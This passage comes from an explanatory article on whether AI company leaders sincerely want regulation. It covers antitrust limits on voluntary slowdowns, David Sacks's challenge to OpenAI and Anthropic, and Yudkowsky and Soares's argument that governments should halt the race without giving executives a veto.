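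Competitors also can't just agree to hold back their products, because antitrust law is meant to prevent such agreements. Amodei asked for the government's help partly for this reason. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) pointed out that the companies could in theory slow their own models at any time. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

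The dare is a useful but not decisive test of whether they meant it. A company could refuse because it was bluffing or because it feared that others would overtake it. Amodei had already said that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In November he asked for a law that would make every American developer wait, which would hold back domestic competitors but not foreign ones.

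### Believing the warning but not the executives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the people most afraid of AI, and among those who trust the executives least. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page on the website for their book, they advise governments against any plan that needs Altman's agreement. They say the executives do not seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with. They consider Hassabis the "least bad" of them because he has kept his word in dealings they know about, but they have little confidence even in that.

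Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the companies' reasoning about the race. They write that if Altman tried to close OpenAI, its backers might well replace him, and that if OpenAI did close, another developer would carry on. The companies treat this as a reason to keep building, but Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should halt the race worldwide and give the companies no veto.

Coxon reached a similar view from inside the industry, writing that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Neither position depends on the executives lying. If a sincere chief executive and a cynical one would both keep building, a government that believes the danger is real has the same reason to regulate either.
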